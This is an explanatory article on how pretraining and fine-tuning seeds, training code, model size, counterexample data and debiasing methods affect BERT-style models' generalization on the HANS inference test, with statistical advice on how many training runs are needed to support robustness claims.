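Five pretrainings are too few to measure the effect of the pretraining seed well, and pretraining a large model hundreds of times would be very expensive. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) used small Transformers and an artificial task instead. They pretrained 278 six-layer models that differed only in their initial weights and data order.

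The pretraining text consists of statements about 5,175 cities, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. It never gives their coordinates. A model that predicts such statements well must have learned something about where the cities are.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to take four cities and state the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. Answers within 10 degrees counted as correct. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The in-distribution test used held-out examples of this kind, and the out-of-distribution test used examples with cities from both regions.

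The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, and the median model got 89% of the in-distribution examples right. On the mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, where chance is 0.06. Yang and Park count a score as generalization only if it is above 0.205. Of the 278 models, 216 did not reach that level, and only 15 scored 0.30 or more.

Pretraining loss predicted these results only weakly. Its correlation with accuracy on the mixed examples was −0.41, but the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 best. To remove the remaining differences in loss, Yang and Park went back to the point where each run's held-out loss first reached 0.960 and fine-tuned 266 models from there. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and mostly the same models did well as before.

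They also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each to compare the two seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance. This share is calculated like the BERT shares, but with 14 runs per group instead of 20. F was 125, so the share is 124 / (124 + 14), or about 90%.

That figure is probably too high for typical models, because Yang and Park picked the seven to cover the whole range of results, which increases the variance between models and therefore the share. The seven include one of the three models that scored at least 0.40 and one of the 12 that scored between 0.30 and 0.40. About two-thirds of random selections of seven would contain no model from either group. When Yang and Park repeated the comparison with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tunings of each, the share was 73.6%.

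The fine-tuning seed mattered most for the models with mid-range scores. One scored from 0.09 to 0.31 over its 14 runs, while the two worst models never exceeded 0.10.

Neither the initial weights nor the data order made a pretraining seed good by itself. Yang and Park took ten seeds and pretrained a model for each of the 90 new combinations of one seed's weights with another seed's data order. A seed's original score had almost no correlation with the scores of its weights under other orders (−0.12) or of its order with other weights (0.02). The best new combination scored 0.36, although the two seeds it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25. They pretrained each combination only once, so chance may explain some individual scores, but the overall pattern matches the fine-tuning results of Dodge and colleagues, where the combination also mattered more than either part.

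### Transferring representations between models

Yang and Park attribute the differences to the models' representations, the patterns of internal numbers (activations) that stand for each city. In a separate version of the experiment, they first tested whether a correct map would help by adding each city's true coordinates to the activations during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 0.17 to 0.90. It stayed at 0.17 when they shuffled the coordinates so that each city had a fixed but wrong position, which shows that the improvement came from the correct geometry.

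They then tried to transfer a good model's representation to a poor one. They continued the poor model's pretraining with an extra loss, the squared distance between its activations in the fifth layer and those of the good model, the teacher, on the same text:

L = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Yang and Park kept this extra loss during fine-tuning. Two poor models that had scored 0.10 and 0.07 after ordinary fine-tuning now scored 0.28 and 0.27. For comparison, they trained the same models to copy the teacher's next-token predictions on the pretraining text. The models' top predictions then matched the teacher's on 83% or 84% of tokens, up from 81%, but both models still scored only 0.07 on the mixed examples.

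This is good evidence that models can make nearly the same predictions and still differ in what they can learn from fine-tuning. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the student and teacher already agreed on most of the pretraining text, which left little behavior to copy. The benefit also depended on the teacher's continued influence. When Yang and Park dropped the extra loss before fine-tuning, one poor model reached 0.20 then fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to undo much of the transferred representation.

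Another of their experiments suggests a way to find poor pretraining runs without out-of-distribution data. In ordinary fine-tuning, even the poor models learned the in-distribution examples, apparently by changing their representations to fit them. Yang and Park added a loss that slowed such changes. The poor models could then no longer learn the task properly, and in-distribution accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 across the 278 models. This accuracy separated the models that generalized from those that did not with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If this also worked for BERT, researchers could screen checkpoints using only MNLI data, but Yang and Park tested it only on the city models.

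### Partial replication in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the transfer with Pythia, a family of language models, using ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. For the out-of-distribution test, they asked the models which country a person lives in, using people for whom that question never appeared in the training data. Across the ten pretraining runs, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for those with 410 million.

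The worst of the smaller models scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.403 when Yang and Park trained it to match a stronger model's activations at layer 10 of 12. As a control, they kept its activations close to its original ones, and it scored 0.256. With the larger models, they tried 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, late layer and strength of the extra loss. In 22 of them, every run with a teacher beat every control run. Matching earlier layers added little or nothing beyond the control, and copying the teacher's predictions again had little effect.

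These results support the claim about representations but not the claim that the pretraining seed dominates. Yang and Park compared the ten pretraining runs with a single fine-tuning seed, so they could not calculate the pretraining seed's share of the variance. They also chose the teachers by how well the models performed when fine-tuning could change their representations only slowly. One of the two larger teachers had scored 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, the bottom of the range. A pretrained model can apparently have a useful representation that ordinary fine-tuning does not use.

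### Why the pretraining shares differ

The pretraining seed accounted for about 16% of the variance on HANS and for 74% to 90% in the city experiment. The choice of the seven models explains the difference between 74% and 90%, but not the gap between 16% and 74%.

The tasks are probably the main reason. Pretrained BERT can already tell subjects from objects, but fine-tuning runs differ in whether they lead the model to use that knowledge on HANS. The city models need a single map that covers both regions, and the fine-tuning examples never relate one region to the other, so a model that has not learned such a map in pretraining has little chance of learning it later. The same reasoning may explain why the pretraining seed matters more for spelling errors than for HANS, since a model probably learns to cope with misspelled words mainly from its pretraining text.

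The fine-tuning seed also controlled less in the city experiment. It set only the order of the examples, because the city models kept all their pretrained weights, whereas BERT starts fine-tuning with a new classifier whose weights are random. Yang and Park recorded each model's best accuracy during fine-tuning, which removes some of the variation caused by when training stops.

Size may matter too, but these experiments can't show in which direction. The city models compute 128 numbers per token in each layer and were trained only on statements about geometry, while BERT-large has about 200 times as many weights and was trained on ordinary English.

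The true share for HANS may be well above 16%, since the interval based on five checkpoints extends to 67%. A more precise estimate would need many more pretraining runs, such as the 25 BERT-base checkpoints that Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released with *The MultiBERTs*.

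## Effects of training code, model size and added examples

Besides the seed, researchers training BERT on MNLI can change the training code, use a larger model, train for longer or add examples. Any of these changes might raise the average accuracy on HANS, narrow the spread across seeds or do both, and researchers need runs with several seeds to tell which.

### One model and two training programs

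In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI with two training programs, the standard Hugging Face trainer and their own code, using similar learning rates. Three runs with the Hugging Face trainer averaged 83.7% on MNLI and 54.0% on HANS. Sixteen runs with their own code averaged 84% on MNLI and 69% on HANS.

The standard deviation on HANS was 0.8 points with the Hugging Face trainer and 4 points with the other program. Someone who used only the Hugging Face trainer would have seen three similar scores and might have concluded that BERT-base reliably gets about 54%. The other program's average was higher by 19 times the Hugging Face trainer's standard deviation.

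Suppose a researcher picks one of the two programs at random and then a seed. The standard deviation of the HANS score would be

√[(0.8² + 4²) / 2 + (15 / 2)²] = 8.0 points,

where the first term is the average variance within a program and the second is the variance between the two averages. This is twice the larger seed spread and ten times the smaller one. Two programs are too few to estimate how much training code matters in general, but they are enough to show that the seed spread within one setup can greatly understate the uncertainty about a model's HANS score.

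Results also differ between laboratories, even when one copies another's main training settings. Bhargava and colleagues found published HANS scores for BERT-base ranging from 50.0% to 62.5%, but got 69% themselves. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) repeated the fine-tuning of the 100-run experiment in newer software, with the same checkpoint, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Their ten seeds averaged 52% on HANS, against 57% for the original 100 runs, though both sets of models got 84% on MNLI. Overall HANS scores in the original experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 3 points between runs, so an average of ten runs should vary by only about 1 point, and seeds alone are unlikely to explain the 5-point difference.

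The number of training passes and the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) are two possible causes of the 15-point gap. Bhargava and colleagues trained for four passes with their own code and found that longer training improved HANS accuracy. But another group trained BERT-base for up to 20 passes and reached only 62.5%, so the number of passes can't be the whole explanation. Bhargava and colleagues mention batch size as a possible reason for the larger *spread* under their code but did not test it separately.

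Even the difference in spread is uncertain for BERT-base, because three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the true value behind the 0.8 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.9 points. However, the paper's own code gave the larger standard deviation on nine of the ten models fine-tuned in the ordinary way with both programs. That code probably does raise the average and widen the spread.

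### Model size

The table gives those ten models' mean accuracy on HANS in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets. ALBERT is a variant of BERT with far fewer weights, because all its layers share the same ones.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Hugging Face trainer, 3 runs | Own code | Runs with own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 50.0 (0.0) | 50.0 (0.02) | 5 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 51.0 (0.04) | 52.3 (0.3) | 10 |
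| BERT-small | 29.1 | 50.4 (0.1) | 51.1 (0.3) | 5 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 51.0 (0.3) | 52.0 (0.4) | 5 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 54.0 (0.8) | 69.0 (4.0) | 16 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 72.0 (2.0) | 77.8 (2.4) | 3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 73.1 (1.1) | 77.7 (1.7) | 10 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 80.0 (0.6) | 82.1 (1.0) | 3 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 66.6 (0.8) | 69.2 (2.2) | 4 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 70.6 (2.9) | 70.5 (1.6) | 4 |

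Larger models generally scored higher, but only above a certain size. BERT-medium got about 80% on MNLI but was still close to chance on HANS. The number of weights also predicts scores poorly across model families. ALBERT-base has about a quarter as many weights as BERT-medium and scored more than 15 points higher. RoBERTa-base matched or beat BERT-large with about a third of the weights, perhaps because it was pretrained for longer.

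The smallest models have almost no seed spread because all their runs fail in the same way, as plain ESIM's did. Among the bigger models, the spread does not shrink reliably with size. It rose from BERT-base to BERT-large with the Hugging Face trainer but fell with the other program, and the same happened with ALBERT. RoBERTa-large had a smaller spread than RoBERTa-base with both programs, but a larger one in the experiments of Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), at 1.6 points against 0.9 over five seeds. Most of these figures come from three to five runs, too few to establish a trend. With the ten seeds that Zhou and colleagues used, RoBERTa-large still had a spread of about one point.

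### Counterexamples and longer training

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu and colleagues tried to explain why some pretrained models do better on HANS. They suspected that the models learn from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap heuristics. They counted 727 non-entailed training pairs in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise, about 0.2% of the training set. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had counted 261. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) counted 241 in a training set with 750 pairs held out. The three groups probably matched words differently.

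To test their explanation, Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailed MNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words found in the premise and removed those with the highest overlap before training. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more. With 6.4% of the training set removed, most pretrained models were near chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. This is strong evidence that the models need counterexamples in the fine-tuning data and do not learn word order from pretraining alone. But the 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, most of which have only partial overlap, so the result does not show that the 727 pairs alone are enough.

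Zhang and Pavlick later found a consistent result with a larger model, Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. They continued its fine-tuning on artificial pairs in which full word overlap always meant entailment, and its accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs dropped toward zero.

The counterexamples also take longer to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, its MNLI accuracy leveled off after about three passes, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until around the tenth. The loss on non-entailed training pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 passes to approach zero, much longer than the average loss. A run that stops after the usual three passes has therefore learned most of MNLI but not finished learning the pairs that matter most for HANS. Longer training helps only if the data contain such pairs. Tu and colleagues trained all their models for up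 to 20 passes, and those whose counterexamples had been removed still did poorly on HANS.

Most of the improvement was on the lexical overlap pairs. Counting both entailed and non-entailed pairs, BERT-base averaged 75.8% on lexical overlap, 59.1% on constituent and 52.7% on subsequence. This fits the explanation, since about 85% of the 727 counterexamples contradict only the lexical overlap heuristic.

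Longer training can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) measured accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs after one and six passes through MNLI. The table gives the median accuracy of six runs, in percent.

| Model | Entailed, 1 pass | Not entailed, 1 pass | Entailed, 6 passes | Not entailed, 6 passes |
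|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3 | 3.6 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 91.1 | 27.6 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4 | 9.7 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8 | 81.4 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic by subtracting non-entailed accuracy from entailed accuracy. For BERT-base, this difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but the average of the two accuracies rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%. After six passes, BERT-base answered "entailment" for 62% of the entailed pairs and 56.5% of the non-entailed ones. It had mostly become less likely to answer "entailment", rather than better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. RoBERTa-base's improvement was much more convincing because it kept nearly all its accuracy on the entailed pairs.

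BERT-base's average of 53% here is also far below the 75.8% that Tu and colleagues reported for the same part of HANS. Both groups used batches of 32 examples and similar learning rates. Tu and colleagues allowed many more passes over the training data, which may explain the gap, but differences in code could again be responsible.

There is no good evidence that longer training makes runs more alike. Bandel and colleagues reported medians without any measure of spread. Tu and colleagues gave two different standard deviations for the same BERT-base result of 62.5%, 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. The larger figure is much more plausible. The three heuristics had standard deviations of 4.9, 4.8 and 1.2 points, so if they varied independently, the standard deviation of the overall score would be

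√(4.9² + 4.8² + 1.2²) / 3 = 2.3 points.

A value of 0.2 would require high scores on one heuristic to cancel low scores on another almost exactly in all five runs.

Tu and colleagues also trained on MNLI together with other datasets, including SNLI and two collections of paraphrases. This raised BERT-base's average on HANS from 62.5% to 68.2%. The standard deviation with the added data was 1.8 points, so the spread may have narrowed as well. RoBERTa-base's average fell from 74.1% to 72.8%, and its standard deviation rose from 0.9 to 2.4 points.

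### Adding sentences with subject and object swapped

If MNLI has too few counterexamples, one remedy is to add more. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) generated them automatically from MNLI's own sentences. They used the corpus's grammatical analyses to find hypotheses with a subject, a verb and an object, excluding those with a personal pronoun as subject or object, or with "be" or "have" as the verb. A program then swapped the subject and object and corrected the verb's agreement. In the most successful version, the original hypothesis became the new premise and the swapped sentence became the new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" is paired with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection," which does not follow.

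Some of the new sentences are odd, and some labels are doubtful. For example, the program labels "The buyer met the seller" as not entailing "The seller met the buyer", though it probably does. This noise did no visible harm, since MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%.

Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and trained BERT-base 15 times with each amount, using the 100 existing runs of McCoy and colleagues as the baseline. Average accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs was 28% in the baseline and rose to 46%, 71% and 73% as more pairs were added. The 405 pairs make up only about 0.1% of the training set. If the augmented runs vary as much as the baseline runs, whose standard deviation was 12 points, an average of 15 runs has a standard error of 12 / √15 = 3.1 points. The 45-point gain from adding 1,215 pairs is far too large to be explained by the choice of seeds.

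Min and colleagues did only five runs for each amount of the other kinds of added data, so these averages have a standard error of about 5 points. As a control, they added sentences with shuffled words and random labels, which gave averages of 26%, 19% and 35% for the three amounts, so differences of this size between two five-run averages may be due to chance. Adding passive sentences helped much less than swapping, with averages between 31% and 43% when the premise was an MNLI hypothesis.

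The next table shows how the largest set of swapped sentences affected average accuracy, in percent, on five kinds of lexical overlap pair.

| Construction | Not entailed, MNLI only | Not entailed, 1,215 added | Entailed, MNLI only | Entailed, 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19 | 100 | – | – |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 89 | 100 | 86 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
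| "And" | 45 | 81 | 83 | 66 |
| Passive | 1 | 13 | 100 | 67 |

The added pairs raised the average on subject-object swaps and nearly eliminated the spread between seeds. Min and colleagues plotted every run without giving standard deviations, but their average rounds to 100%, so the true average must be at least 99.5%. The 15 runs together therefore fell at most 7.5 points short of perfect, and no run can have scored below 92.5%. The 100 baseline runs ranged from 0% to 66%.

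It is less clear how the spread changed on the other constructions, because runs could differ widely and still produce the same averages. Min and colleagues also selected each set of added pairs only once, so their runs do not capture variation from the choice of sentences.

The overall HANS score rose much less than accuracy on non-entailed pairs, because accuracy on entailed pairs fell. It went from 57% to 63% with 405 added pairs and to 62% with 1,215. Part of the change came from the models answering "entailment" less often in general, but on prepositional phrases they also became much better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. The baseline models answered "entailment" for 100% of the entailed pairs and 59% of the others, compared with 86% and 11% for models trained with the larger set.

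Min and colleagues designed the experiment to compare two explanations of BERT's failures. The *missed connection hypothesis*, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had proposed, is that BERT knows the syntax but MNLI does not make clear how it bears on inference. If so, a few examples of one construction should also help with others. The *representational inadequacy hypothesis* is that the pretrained model lacks some of the necessary syntax. It would then need many examples, and learning one construction would help little with others.

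The gains on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and "and" support the missed connection hypothesis, because the added pairs were all simple swaps. The gains were smaller elsewhere, with accuracy rising from 5% to 23% on non-entailed subsequence pairs and from 13% to 18% on constituent pairs. Min and colleagues think representational inadequacy may explain why some constructions, especially passives, stayed difficult.

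The passive results also fit another explanation. With the large set, the models answered "entailment" more often on passive pairs where it was wrong (87%) than on those where it was right (67%). They may have learned that a noun after the verb in the premise cannot be the subject of that verb. This rule gives the right answer on the HANS examples for the four constructions that improved most. It fails on passives, where "The tourists supported the authors" does follow from "The authors were supported by the tourists." Some of the apparent gain in syntax may therefore come from a better shortcut based on word order. But the rule can't account for the rise from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary," where the subject comes first in both sentences.

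### HANS scores of newer language models

Researchers still use HANS but seldom report several runs. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) gives separate accuracies for the entailed and non-entailed halves of HANS. Many other recent results come from prompting, where a researcher describes the task to a trained model instead of fine-tuning it. This leaves no fine-tuning seed to vary, but the wording of the prompt is a similarly arbitrary choice.

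Min, Yang and Wein asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether each HANS hypothesis followed from its premise. It scored 82% with one prompt and the temperature set to zero. When they added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. They found that the graphs made GPT-4o more likely to answer "no", which helps on HANS because its premises and hypotheses look very similar even when the correct answer is "no".

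Other scores for prompted models are hard to reconcile with these. *C2PO* (2025) gives 65.1% for GPT-4, while Min, Yang and Wein cite an earlier result of 75% for the older GPT-3.5. The prompts probably differed enough to reverse the expected order of the models. *C2PO* also reports 99.6% on HANS for a DeepSeek model trained with a method meant to remove shortcuts, but only 65.9% on MNLI, far below an ordinary BERT-base. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on HANS and still be poor at inference in general. None of these figures is reported with a spread. Models newer than GPT-4o probably do better, but a single score for one of them would still not show how much the result depends on the prompt.

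In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, three times each on small samples of MNLI or SNLI. They removed the neutral pairs, so chance accuracy was 50% on every test. The table gives results for the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples, with the reported spread after the ± sign.

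| Model | Training data | Accuracy on the same dataset | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion weights | MNLI | 89.0 ± 5.9 | 59.3 ± 6.2 |
| OPT, 30 billion weights | SNLI | 96.1 ± 0.1 | 58.8 ± 5.6 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion weights | MNLI | 87.4 ± 12.0 | 61.5 ± 7.4 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion weights | SNLI | 98.0 ± 0.1 | 66.7 ± 2.7 |

When trained on SNLI, both models follow the same pattern as BERT, with runs that score nearly the same in-distribution but differ much more on HANS. When trained on MNLI, their runs also differ widely on MNLI itself, so some of the HANS spread probably comes from runs that learned the task poorly. The smallest models in the two families had lower HANS spreads after training on MNLI, 2.9 points for OPT and 2.2 for OLMo2, but their average accuracies were close to chance, at 51.7% and 52.7%.

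These large models had almost no counterexamples to learn from. Zhang and Pavlick counted 172 pairs with full word overlap and the label contradiction among about 261,000 entailed and contradictory MNLI pairs. A random sample of 128 has only about an 8% chance of containing at least one of them. The scores of around 60% are therefore a poor guide to how the same models would perform after training on all of MNLI, which Boglioni and colleagues did not test.

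## Testing a robustness claim with several runs

A HANS score can be evidence about one checkpoint or about the procedure that produced it, meaning the architecture, the data and the training recipe together. A single run can support a claim about a checkpoint, such as "this model gets 5% of subject-object swaps right." Claims like "BERT fine-tuned on MNLI ignores word order" and "this training method makes BERT more robust" are about a procedure, and they need more than one run because the same procedure could have produced many other checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues draw this distinction and point out that most published results on BERT come from a small number of released checkpoints.

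A claim about one checkpoint is enough for someone who plans to use only that checkpoint, but a researcher who recommends a training method needs a claim about the method, since readers will train their own models, which will differ from the researcher's.

### How often a useless method appears to work

Suppose a new training method has no effect on HANS, and a researcher compares one run that uses it with one run that does not. In the ten BERT-base runs by Zhou and colleagues, HANS accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.51 points. If scores are normally distributed, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of

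√(1.51² + 1.51²) = 2.14 points,

and the useless method will appear at least 2 points better about 17% of the time. Other groups have found a wider spread. *Guide the Learner* (2023) gives BERT-base a standard deviation of 2.69 points on HANS and 0.21 on MNLI, which would raise the chance of such a false gain to 30%.

An ordinary significance test on the test items cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the seed. With 30,000 pairs and accuracies near 62%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 / 30,000), or 0.4 points, so a 2-point gap is five standard errors. This is strong evidence that one checkpoint is better than the other on pairs like these, but very weak evidence that the method made it better.

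To support a claim about the method, the researcher needs several runs of each procedure. The usual formula for the number of runs per method is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true gain. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real.

| Test | Standard deviation | True gain | Runs per method |
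|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 1.51 | 2 | 9 |
| HANS | 2.69 | 2 | 29 |
| HANS | 2.69 | 7 | 3 |
| Non-entailed lexical overlap | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| Subject-object swaps | 17 | 10 | 46 |

These figures treat the standard deviation as known. A t-test, which estimates it from the runs themselves, needs about one more run per method.

The estimate of σ is a larger source of uncertainty. Ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.51 points are compatible with a true value from 1.0 to 2.8, so the number of runs required in the first row, given as nine, could be as low as five or as high as 30. A new method can also change the spread, in which case the old and new methods need separate estimates.

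The assumption that scores are normally distributed also fails in some cases. Accuracy on subject-object swaps had a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points across the 100 BERT runs, and a normal distribution with those values would put 13% of runs below zero. The 100 runs also formed a large group and a small one with different average scores on lexical overlap. The average of many runs is closer to normally distributed than a single score, so the formula is more reliable when its answer is 23 runs than when it is three.

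### Reporting the best of several runs

False gains become much more common when a researcher reports only the best run. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On HANS, that is 2.3 points overall and about 18 points on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples.

If a researcher compares the best of ten runs of a useless method with one baseline run, the method will look better ten times out of eleven. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.51 points, the method will look at least 2 points better about 57% of the time, compared with 17% when the method and the baseline each have one run. Taking the best of ten runs for both makes the comparison fair, but both scores are then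 too high to describe a typical run.

Choosing the run with the best MNLI score barely biases the HANS result. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, MNLI and HANS scores had a rank correlation of only 0.07, so the best of ten runs on MNLI would be about 0.07 × 1.54 = 0.1 standard deviations above average on HANS. Its HANS score is close to a random draw, so the researcher still needs several runs.

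### Debiasing methods

Several groups have changed the training objective to make BERT rely less on word overlap, an approach known as debiasing. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a weak model on features such as the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. If the weak model gets a pair right, a shortcut is probably enough to classify it. They then compared several ways of making BERT learn more from the other pairs.

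*Reweighting* multiplies the loss on each pair by 1 − b, where b is the weak model's probability for the correct label. *Product of experts* multiplies BERT's probability for each label by the weak model's and rescales the results to sum to one. Training updates only BERT, and the test predictions come from BERT without the weak model.

Suppose BERT gives each label a probability of one third. If a pair is entailed and the weak model gives entailment 0.8, the combined probability is also 0.8 and the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22, so BERT learns little from that pair. If the correct label is neutral and the weak model gives it only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The few pairs that contradict the shortcut therefore have much more influence on training.

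In a third version, *learned-mixin*, BERT learns how much weight to give the weak model for each pair. Training can reduce that weight to zero, so Clark and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to discourage this.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, instead kept every pair at full weight but trained BERT to be less confident on pairs that a shortcut can solve. In their method, *confidence regularization*, an ordinary fine-tuned BERT acts as a teacher. If it gives label j the probability pⱼ, the new model's target for that label is

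pⱼ^(1 − b) / Σ pₖ^(1 − b)

where the sum runs over the three labels. When b is 0, the targets equal the teacher's probabilities. When b is 0.8, teacher probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26.

These methods all require a researcher to know the shortcut in advance. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) avoids this with a method called *self-debiasing*. The weak model is a copy of BERT fine-tuned for three passes on only 2,000 MNLI pairs, so little data that it learned mostly shortcuts.

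The table compares the gains on HANS with the uncertainty from random seeds. The eight-run results are from Clark and colleagues, and the five-run results are from the two papers by Utama and colleagues.

| Method | Runs | Ordinary BERT | With the method | Gain | Standard error of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 8 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Product of experts | 8 | 62.4 | 67.9 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
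| Learned-mixin, no penalty | 8 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 8 | 62.4 | 66.2 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 5 | 61.1 | 64.9 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Product of experts | 5 | 61.1 | 69.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 5 | 61.1 | 69.1 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Self-debiasing, reweighting | 5 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 7.1 | 1.7 |

*Mind the Trade-off* gives standard deviations, from 1.1 points for ordinary BERT to 2.6 for product of experts. The other two papers give none for HANS, so the standard errors in those rows assume a standard deviation of 2.69 points, taken from *Guide the Learner*. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between runs and suspected that combining two models made it worse.

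With this many runs, seeds alone can't plausibly explain gains of 5 to 8 points. The 1.6-point gain from learned-mixin without a penalty is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. With the penalty, the gain was 3.8 points, but Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by its results on the test set, which can inflate a score just as reporting the best run can. Utama and colleagues got the same gain when they reused that strength in new runs, so lucky seeds probably did not produce it. The chosen strength may still suit HANS better than it would suit another test.

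The experiments are too small to rank the better methods. Confidence regularization and product of experts differ by 0.1 points on HANS, with a standard error of 1.3. Detecting a true difference of 1 point would take about 36 runs per method, even with a standard deviation of 1.51. The evidence for preferring confidence regularization comes from MNLI, where it kept ordinary BERT's accuracy of 84.3% while product of experts lost more than a point.

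Copying scores from other papers adds another error. In the paper on self-debiasing, Utama and colleagues took the reweighting score of 69.2% from Clark and colleagues but subtracted their own baseline of 61.5%, so reweighting appears to gain 7.7 points instead of 6.8. This 0.9-point error exceeds some of the differences between methods in their table. Using a different training program changes scores far more. Bhargava and colleagues reached 69% on HANS with ordinary fine-tuning, about as much as the best debiasing methods here.

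Self-debiasing also adds a source of randomness, because the weak model varies with the 2,000 pairs used to train it. Utama and colleagues trained ten weak models with different seeds. Most scored between 61% and 65% on MNLI, but one did no better than random guessing, a failure that is easy to spot and discard.

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) tested essentially the same method as product of experts. The main text doesn't give a standard deviation or the number of runs. It reports F1 scores instead of accuracy, but the accuracies can be calculated from the two F1 scores because HANS has equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs. On non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, accuracy rose from about 4% to 62% with a weak model based on word overlap.

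The baseline is slightly worse than the worst of the 100 BERT runs, so an unlucky seed or different training code may have exaggerated the gain. But 62% is above the 55% scored by the best of those runs, so much of the gain is probably real. Accuracy was even higher, at about 69%, with a weak model that saw only the hypothesis and so could not measure overlap. If each figure comes from one run, a 7-point gap in this category is very weak evidence of a real difference.

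Some later gains are closer in size to the variation between seeds. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) describes a way to build less biased training data. Training on this data instead of the original MNLI raised HANS accuracy by up to 13.3 points, but the gain for RoBERTa-large was 2.9 points. RoBERTa-large had a standard deviation of about 1 point in the runs by Zhou and colleagues, so with one run per training set, a gain that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time.

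### What a reliable gain consists of

More runs make an average more precise, but they don't show what has changed in the model. Clark and colleagues report scores for each heuristic, and these show where the 6.8-point gain from reweighting came from.

| Heuristic | Entailed, ordinary | Entailed, reweighted | Not entailed, ordinary | Not entailed, reweighted | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
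| Lexical overlap | 96.3 | 67.9 | 49.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 |
| Subsequence | 99.6 | 84.3 | 7.9 | 44.9 | +10.9 |
| Constituent | 99.3 | 81.0 | 22.3 | 59.6 | +9.5 |

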